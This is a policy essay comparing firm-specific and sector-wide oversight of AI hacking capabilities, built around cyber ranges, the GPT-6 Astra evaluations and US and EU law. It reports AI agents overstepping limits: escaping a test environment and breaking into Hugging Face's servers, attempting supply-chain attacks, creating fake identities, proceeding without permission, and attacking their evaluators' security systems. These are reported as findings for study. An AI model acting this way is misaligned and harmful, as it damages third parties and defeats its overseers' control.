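# Overseeing AI hacking capabilities: testing individual developers or tracking the whole field

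## What offensive cyber capability is, and what a regulator can watch

Offensive cyber capability is an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability to do some or all of the work of breaking into computer systems, from finding a flaw in one program to taking over a whole network. Governments can monitor it in two broad ways. Under firm-specific oversight, officials test a particular developer's model or inspect the company, and hold that developer responsible for the result. Under sector-wide oversight, they measure what the field as a whole can do, regardless of who built the systems, and respond with general rules, warnings or defences. Neither term has a settled legal meaning.

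### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of steps. A standard version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven. Attackers study the target (reconnaissance), prepare malicious code (weaponisation), get the code to the target (delivery) and use it to trigger a flaw (exploitation). They then plant software that lets them stay (installation), open a channel to direct it (command and control) and carry out their goal, such as copying or encrypting files (actions on objectives). Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) built Google DeepMind's tests around this chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*.

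Much of the technical difficulty of an attack lies in finding a flaw and exploiting it. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program or its settings that lets an outsider do something the designers didn't intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, for instance to run the attacker's own commands on the machine. A successful exploit usually gives the attacker access to only one computer, which seldom holds anything valuable. The rest of the work is lateral movement, which means collecting passwords, gaining higher permissions and moving from machine to machine.

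Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from AI is that it could drastically reduce the effort needed for the hard stages of an attack. Finding an unknown flaw can take experts months, which has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. On their account, a model changes who is able to attack if it removes such a bottleneck, but changes little if it only speeds up something attackers already find easy.

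Defenders need the same skills as attackers, because they have to find flaws first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models but has no regulatory powers, used several leading models to look for flaws in a copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a path of five linked steps by which an ordinary user could have reached other users' data. One model found it for less than £150 in computing charges. An intruder with the same model and starting access could have used the path before AISI's engineers closed it.

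After finding flaws, a defender must work out which ones matter, write repairs and get them installed. When AISI asked models only to read the source code, the models produced a long list of supposedly serious problems. Many turned out to be harmless, and the most experienced engineers had to spend time sorting them. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the target of an attack and its defender are often different organisations. A hospital may depend on one firm for antivirus software, another for network protection and dozens of software makers for repairs. Many small organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, cannot afford a security team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that helpful and harmful requests look alike, which creates a dilemma for policy because a model that refuses every question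 about hacking also refuses to help the people doing the repairs.

### Single challenges, cyber ranges and time horizons

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The simplest cyber evaluation is a single capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable system, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. Such challenges are cheap to run and easy to score, and evaluators can set their difficulty from beginner to expert, but they go out of date quickly. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on them 73% of the time.

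Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion needs dozens of steps in the right order. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out the whole sequence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Evaluators can count the steps a model completes, so a range is informative even when no model finishes it. But AISI's ranges have had no active defenders, and models haven't been penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Completing a range, as Mythos Preview was the first to do, is therefore evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks, but it doesn't show how the model would do against well-defended ones.

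A time horizon summarises a model's results on many tasks as one number. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. AISI first assigns each task the time a human expert would need, using actual timings for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all of them and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which means it would succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes.

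Horizons are useful because evaluators can plot them against time. If the horizon at the start is H₀ and it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

A doubling time of six months, to take a round number, means a fourfold rise in a year. AISI fits an exponential curve to the most capable models at each date, and warns that the curve is neither a forecast nor a law. The doubling time also doesn't show that models fail at some tasks people do quickly and manage others that people find hard.

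### What a score depends on

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that block suspicious inputs or outputs. Testing with "safeguards off" means testing a version without these refusals and filters. An evaluator who left them on would learn how well the model refuses, but much less about what it could do for someone who bypassed them. In the United States, the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. A high score in such a test shows what the model can do without safeguards, but not how much of that an ordinary customer could obtain.

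A model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report on a set of challenges at the research organisation RAND. People with up to eight hours and help from leading chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers then gave the same challenges to newer models running inside Claude Code, a harness for programming work, and the models solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from a better harness, because both changed at once and people were also much less involved. It does show that the chatbot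 result was a poor guide to what a novice could do months later.

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's full ability. It includes the choice of harness and the budget of tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates horizons and up to 100 million on its ranges, where it expects larger budgets would raise performance further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes cases in which outsiders reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber ability than testing before release had found. A published score therefore describes a model with a particular harness and token budget, and a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the test did not draw out its full ability.

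Who can use the ability depends on how the developer distributes the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can log requests, close accounts and change the safeguards for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can then run it privately and retrain it to remove the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Lohn adds an intermediate case, in which a few companies control the best models but have so many customers, or such lax competitors, that their control over use is weak. Oversight that relies on asking a company to restrict access gives strong control over a served model but hardly any over an open-weight model once its parameters are public.

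### What the regulator measures and whom the rule binds

What a regulator measures does not determine who must act on the results, though discussions of oversight often treat the two as one question. The regulator may measure a model, a company or the whole field. The duty to act may fall on one developer, on all developers, or on the operators and software makers who must defend themselves.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes setting a rule's scope as deciding which entities must meet which obligations, usually by means of thresholds. It describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Most early AI thresholds were based on the number of computing operations used in training, with the line set at 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order. This is model-based regulation,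 in which a feature of the model triggers the rule, although the duty falls on its developer. Entity-based regulation instead uses a feature of the company, such as revenue or research spending, and covers the company's conduct as a whole. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prefers to focus on the company because models change form too fast for thresholds to keep up.

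Three examples show how the answers combine.

| Example | What the regulator measures | Whom it binds | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test before release, as at CAISI | One model | Its developer, by agreement | Whether and how to release the model |
| An audit duty for companies above a set revenue | The company: revenue triggers the duty, and the auditor examines conduct | Every developer above the line | Whether a company must change its practices |
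| A published trend estimate, as at AISI | The field | Nobody directly | How soon governments and businesses need stronger defences |

A single legal instrument can cover both AI developers and those who defend computer systems, but bind only the defenders. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, provides for a voluntary review of advanced models before release. It also requires the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to issue binding directives on the defence of civilian government systems, according to a summary in WSGR Data Advisor, a legal publication.

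The two approaches can share data. AISI builds its trend from tests of individual models, and it would have little data without access to those models, sometimes before release. Judging an individual model can also require knowledge of the whole field. Toner and Fist, in an early discussion of how to define "frontier AI", distinguish models that are currently ahead of all others from models above a fixed level of risk. An official who uses the first meaning has to know where the rest of the field stands to decide whether a model counts. The same knowledge is needed to assess marginal capability, which is what a model adds to what an attacker could already do with the best publicly available tools.

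Officials with different responsibilities can reach different decisions from the same data. Suppose a new model scores exactly where the trend predicted. An official who tracks the field learns that the earlier forecast still holds and leaves the advice to hospitals and banks unchanged. An official responsible for that one model may still have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release. Or suppose a developer builds a much stronger model and keeps it in-house. There is no immediate decision to make about public release, but the result is still a warning to everyone else, because other developers may build one as strong.

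The two purposes call for different test designs. Comparing models over several years requires the same harness and token budget throughout, and AISI accepts that its token cap understates what the newest models can do. To judge whether one model is dangerous, testers need the strongest harness and the largest budget available. The same laboratory can run both tests, but the trend figure is not an upper limit on any one model's ability.

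In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI systems could not carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, together with an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. Officials therefore had to decide whether they were dealing with one company's exceptional model or with a level of capability that the whole field was reaching. The executive order and the suspension of two Anthropic models followed in June.

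## The case for testing each developer's model before release

Testing before release is firm-specific oversight in its narrowest form. It concerns one model, one developer, and a decision about whether and how that model goes out. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Dangerous ability arrives in particular models and doesn't rise evenly across the field.
2. The developer holds the access and information that anyone would need to see it early.
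3. Release is the last point at which anyone can hold the ability back.
4. A government can make a named developer answerable.

If these premises are true, officials who wait for the field-wide trend to change will be reacting to a model that customers, and probably some attackers, already have. There is a serious objection to each premise, and some premises have better evidence than others.

### Steady progress and a sudden jump

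Most of the evidence that ability can arrive suddenly comes from AISI's cyber ranges, although their early results showed steady progress. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. These were The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system of the kind that runs power and water plants. Each generation of models did better than the one before. Every tenfold increase in tokens also raised performance by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator.

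Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a corporate range, in April 2026 but failed on Cooling Tower, an industrial one. AISI found that it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the Cooling Tower network, so the failure is poor evidence about what it could do to industrial equipment. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions has since referred to a completed industrial range. It also mentions a 60% success rate on the corporate range, which it treats as unconfirmed.

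AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges had a planted weakness. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim this time was to find out whether a model could find and exploit a way through a company network when nobody had deliberately left one. AISI worked with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design.

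The range imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network with three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Each forest has its own administrators, who use a dedicated workstation. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the computers looks for malicious activity. A model starts on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login. It has to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator. The hash is a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse as a credential. AISI gave the models this objective and no hints.

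| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models come from OpenAI. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested those hypotheses with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before.

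AISI listed many caveats. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, and no security team watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, including Credential Guard, which makes login secrets harder to steal. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and the network had no cloud services, although most organisations now depend on them. The most damaging problem was a mistake in the router's settings that let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise".

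Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what a model can do from inside such a company's network. It doesn't show that a model can get in from the internet. The comparison between models also holds up well, because GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start. If it did, the router mistake can't explain why it failed every time while its successors never failed. Some of the test's limits also led it to understate what the models can do. AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

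According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

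### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

AISI's wrong forecast for the Zero Energy range is evidence against planning from the field's overall trend instead of examining each model. A critic of the first premise could accept all of the above and still favor such planning, but AISI was well placed to do it. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year and progress still exceeded them.

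Part of the surprise may come from how the range is scored. A model either recovers the administrator's hash or fails, even if it gets most of the way, so gradual improvement can look like a leap. Tests with many separate tasks make gradual improvement easier to see. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 (15%) and Astra 86 (38%). That is a large gain for one generation, but Sol could already solve some of the challenges. On a separate set of tasks that involved evading detection, the two models scored almost the same, at 51% and 52%.

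Training itself may also provide a warning. OpenAI has published a series of log-perplexity figures, which measure how poorly a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to reason and use tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress came from later training. It then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Someone following the figures would have expected a stronger model, but the figures don't indicate which abilities will appear at which level. Nobody outside OpenAI could follow them until the company decided to publish them.

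An outsider could thus have predicted that hacking ability would keep rising, but probably not how far it would rise in one model or when. The useful early warning came from testing the model. In August, nearly four months before AISI published its results, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. One missed forecast is weak evidence for a general rule, though, and AISI may forecast better next time.

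*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, objects to the first premise on different grounds. It argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because the danger comes from the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. Testers can partly address this objection by supplying a strong harness, but they can't try every harness an attacker might build later.

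### What only the developer can see

Before release, outsiders can run a model only if its developer agrees. Even after release, testers need the developer to supply a version without safeguards.

The developer also knows things that affect how a score should be read. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. An outsider with only that score couldn't have told how much of it came from recalling answers seen in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried about this contamination, so it wrote a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers.

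But a company that controls the information can also choose what to emphasise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as the company's most aligned, meaning the most reliable in doing what its users intend. The security vendor Socket compared the announcement with the system card, the technical report that accompanied it. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the announcement omitted some of the outside testers' findings. In simulations, Astra had attempted supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install). It had also created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without receiving it.

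Some claims are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The blog TechTrenches replied in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one.

These are good reasons to distrust a developer's summary of its own tests, but weaker reasons to give up testing. The findings that Socket complains about exist only because OpenAI let other people examine the model and published what they found. An outside tester can check what a model does even when nobody can check its training schedule. The second premise therefore supports giving independent testers access much more than it supports relying on the developer's word. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders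 who work within the company.

### From first notice to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows what a pre-release test involves and who does each part. First, somebody has to report that a model may be dangerous while it is still in development. OpenAI did this itself on 7 August 2026, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical". This is the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The results were only days old. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions.

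The next step is to give outsiders access. OpenAI said that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations, and recommend security controls to outside testers. These controls matter because a cyber test can itself do harm. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AISI has also published an incident report on one of its own exercises.

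Testers may also have little time. AISI's pre-launch work on GPT-6.2 Astra lasted from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. A typical successful run by the slower GPT-6 Astra takes almost two days, so testers with a four-day window would have to run many copies at once. They would have little chance to repeat the work if they found a problem such as a wrong router setting.

Testers then elicit the model's hacking capabilities with its safeguards off or reduced. OpenAI combined automated tests with assessments by human experts, who had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that began when the user opened a web file. The chain escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws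 to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Irregular, the outside evaluator, tested Astra on real products with no planted flaws. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also found a way to run code through a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit. Separately, Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten long attack scenarios. Its average success rate across the ten was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

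Somebody must then compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI wrote the threshold and also made the comparison. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Working alone, it can discover zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and write exploits that work against them.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

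On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. The outside evidence was less clear-cut. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest category, and Astra failed most of the challenges Irregular rated medium or hard.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI's experts may have used different targets and more effort, and neither company defines "hardened" precisely. But OpenAI describes in detail only successes against one browser and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" systems. The designation looks like a cautious judgement from incomplete evidence, which is appropriate when a developer is unsure. AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating for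 both Astra models, though Zero Energy is a simulation and is mainly relevant to the second condition.

Once testers decide that the ability is dangerous, they test the safeguards. OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, and the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one in twelve, and an attacker can try again, so OpenAI also uses filters that inspect requests and answers, and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

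OpenAI also tested whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave the model very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The launch announcement gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be a similar test. Outside testers saw Astra overstep its instructions in other simulations, so its result here can't be generalised beyond this kind of temptation.

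The last step is to set conditions on release. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, then opened it to paying customers over the following days. It restricted the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme named Daybreak Blue. It also warned ordinary users that the new monitors might slow or stop legitimate work.

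OpenAI made the decisions, although outsiders supplied some of the evidence. AISI could not have stopped the release of either model. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, so the businesses that the NCSC was urging to review their defences did not learn of them until about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch.

### Whether release is the last chance

The third premise is clearly true of open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. It is less obvious for served models, which the developer can still restrict or withdraw. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what customers have already done with it. An exploit written with the model keeps working until the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix.

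A more troublesome objection is that testing just before release is too late. Developers use new models internally first, often for months, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. OpenAI accepts the point, naming two dangers, malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised actions, and saying that the second applies to internal development as well as to release. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one. TechTrenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work this rule forbids and which is exempt as safety research.

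Testing can begin earlier, as it did with Astra in August, but only if the developer notices and reports a problem. Release is the last good opportunity to keep a dangerous ability away from outside attackers, but checks for danger from the model's own actions need to happen well before then.

Some critics also fear that delay would hand the lead to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models after release, partly by training on their outputs. If this is worth six months of progress and American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The article presents this as a hypothetical, with caveats. Where it applies, holding a model back for testing reduces the American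 lead less than it seems to. Other developers may still reach the same ability on their own, in which case the delay only gives defenders time to prepare.

### Whether a named developer is answerable

When oversight focuses on one company's model, officials know whom to question, whose promises to check and who must make changes. They can't learn this from a rising trend across the field. The objection is that officials can identify a company without being able to hold it accountable. For example, OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, judged whether Astra met it and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. TechTrenches similarly complains that Anthropic's pause lasts until Anthropic itself is satisfied.

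Published thresholds give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Because OpenAI had put its definition in writing, readers could compare Irregular's finding on hardened targets with the company's claim, and AISI could say whether its own results agreed. A company that ignored its own threshold would have to do so publicly. This accountability is modest, however, and depends on the company continuing to publish. Stronger accountability requires a government to take over some of the steps or make them compulsory.

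### Testing provisions in American and European law

The American executive order of 2 June 2026 keeps pre-release testing voluntary. It provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, agencies are to develop a framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so it gives officials no power to hold a model back.

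Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make the review compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the Commerce Department write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model posed serious cyber threats or could help someone develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security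 clearances to replace a government review.

The European Union's AI Act already requires evaluation of some models, but leaves it to their developers. Since August 2025, the requirement has applied to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training compute exceeds a threshold set in the Act. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose.

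The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets out how to assess a model's risks. Cyber offence is one of four risks that signatories must always examine. It covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automating the discovery of flaws or lowering the skill an attacker needs. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, check whether the model stays within it, and report to the EU's AI Office. They must normally bring in independent evaluators too, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find a qualified one.

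| | US order of June 2026 | American AI Security Act (bill) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is testing compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who tests? | Government agencies | The NSA | The developer, normally with outside evaluators if it has signed the Code |
| Time limit for government review | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | None, because the Act requires no official review before release |
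| Must the developer wait for official clearance? | No | Generally yes | No |

The European rules address the risk that a developer won't test at all, but they let the developer interpret its own results, which was the main weakness in the Astra case. The American bill would give that judgement to the NSA, but the agency might not have enough time. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a single 60-day review would have taken up most of the interval, and the NSA would have had other companies' models to examine as well. The bill's sponsors anticipated delay, so the bill allows a developer to deploy its model if the government doesn't finish within the prescribed period. This protects companies from being held up indefinitely, but it also means that a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed NSA ran out of time.

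## The case for regulating the company as a whole

Even a compulsory review by the NSA would begin only once a developer had a model to release, and would judge only that model. An AI developer's safety also depends on such things as how the company guards its research, who may stop an experiment, and what staff do when an alarm goes off. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan therefore argue that the law should focus on the large companies that build the most advanced systems. They accept that rules for particular models and uses still have a place, and they take no position on how strict the rules for companies should be.

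### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it required their developers to plan against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. No research had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations, and the bill's supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

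Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this proxy stopped tracking ability almost at once. They don't object to rough proxies in general, which the law uses all the time. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. o1 did better when it had more computing time to work on a question, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that time. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at writing software, a skill that matters for hacking.

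A fixed threshold also covers too many models, because more ordinary models exceed it as computing gets cheaper. A small staff of officials then has to oversee them all. Officials could raise the threshold, but they would first have to decide what counts as training compute. A developer may use one model to write practice material for another, restart a failed training run halfway, or let a model keep learning after release. Two states with the same threshold in their laws might disagree about whether the compute used in these cases counts.

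Regulators could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is premature, because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Developers would also have a reason not to look for such properties, since finding one would bring them under regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main worry here is deception by models, which is very hard to measure. Hacking is easier. AISI's ranges and Irregular's challenges have flaws, but officials can use them to measure hacking ability, and the American executive order of June 2026 already relies on a cyber benchmark. The argument against compute thresholds is therefore stronger than the argument against capability thresholds, at least for cyber risk.

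### The company's conduct, and the precedent of banking

The more important half of the paper concerns risks that no rule about models would cover. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system, although none crosses a threshold alone. It might also use a powerful model only inside the company, where the danger depends partly on what else the model can access.

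The precedents come from finance and insurance, where many American rules depend on the size of the institution, whereas each medicine needs its own approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by how the risk arises. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory doesn't usually make that pill more dangerous. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, because users find new ways around a model's safeguards and developers keep changing the software around it.

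The comparison with banking is persuasive on why supervision has to be continuous but less helpful on what a supervisor should look for. A bank examiner can measure capital and count bad loans, while there is no equally settled measure of how well an AI company contains its experiments.

The paper's sample legal wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The authors expect the list of such companies to change much more slowly than the list of leading models, and estimate that it would include five to ten firms in the United States. The companies' duties could range from regular public disclosure to something like nuclear regulation, with licences and constant inspection. As intermediate options, the authors mention a chief risk officer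 who reports to the board and independent auditors for especially risky decisions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A year after the paper appeared, its argument gained a concrete example in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The agents left their test environment while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws without human help. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

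OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached systems or accounts belonging to customers of two other services, and broke into part of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets. No malicious user was involved, and OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to attempts to complete the tests. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI found that the research model was the main driver of the intrusion.

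In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour, because models sometimes received rewards after getting round obstacles in unintended ways. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

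A test before release would have come too late, because the research model was still internal and the harm came from a test. More testing without rules on how a company contains its tests could have increased the danger. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before deployment.

The incident is weaker evidence that company regulation would have worked. OpenAI already had a monitoring tool and people on call to respond to it. The tool raised an alert, but the people who responded made the wrong decision. A law can require a company to have an escalation procedure, but it can't guarantee that staff will use good judgement. It is plausible that an outside supervisor with regular access would have asked in June why agents were still reaching the internet a month after somebody had noticed, though nobody can show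 this.

Access would also have improved the later investigation. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excluded the alerts of May and June, so the public account of how OpenAI handled its warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

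### State laws, two federal bills and a company's draft

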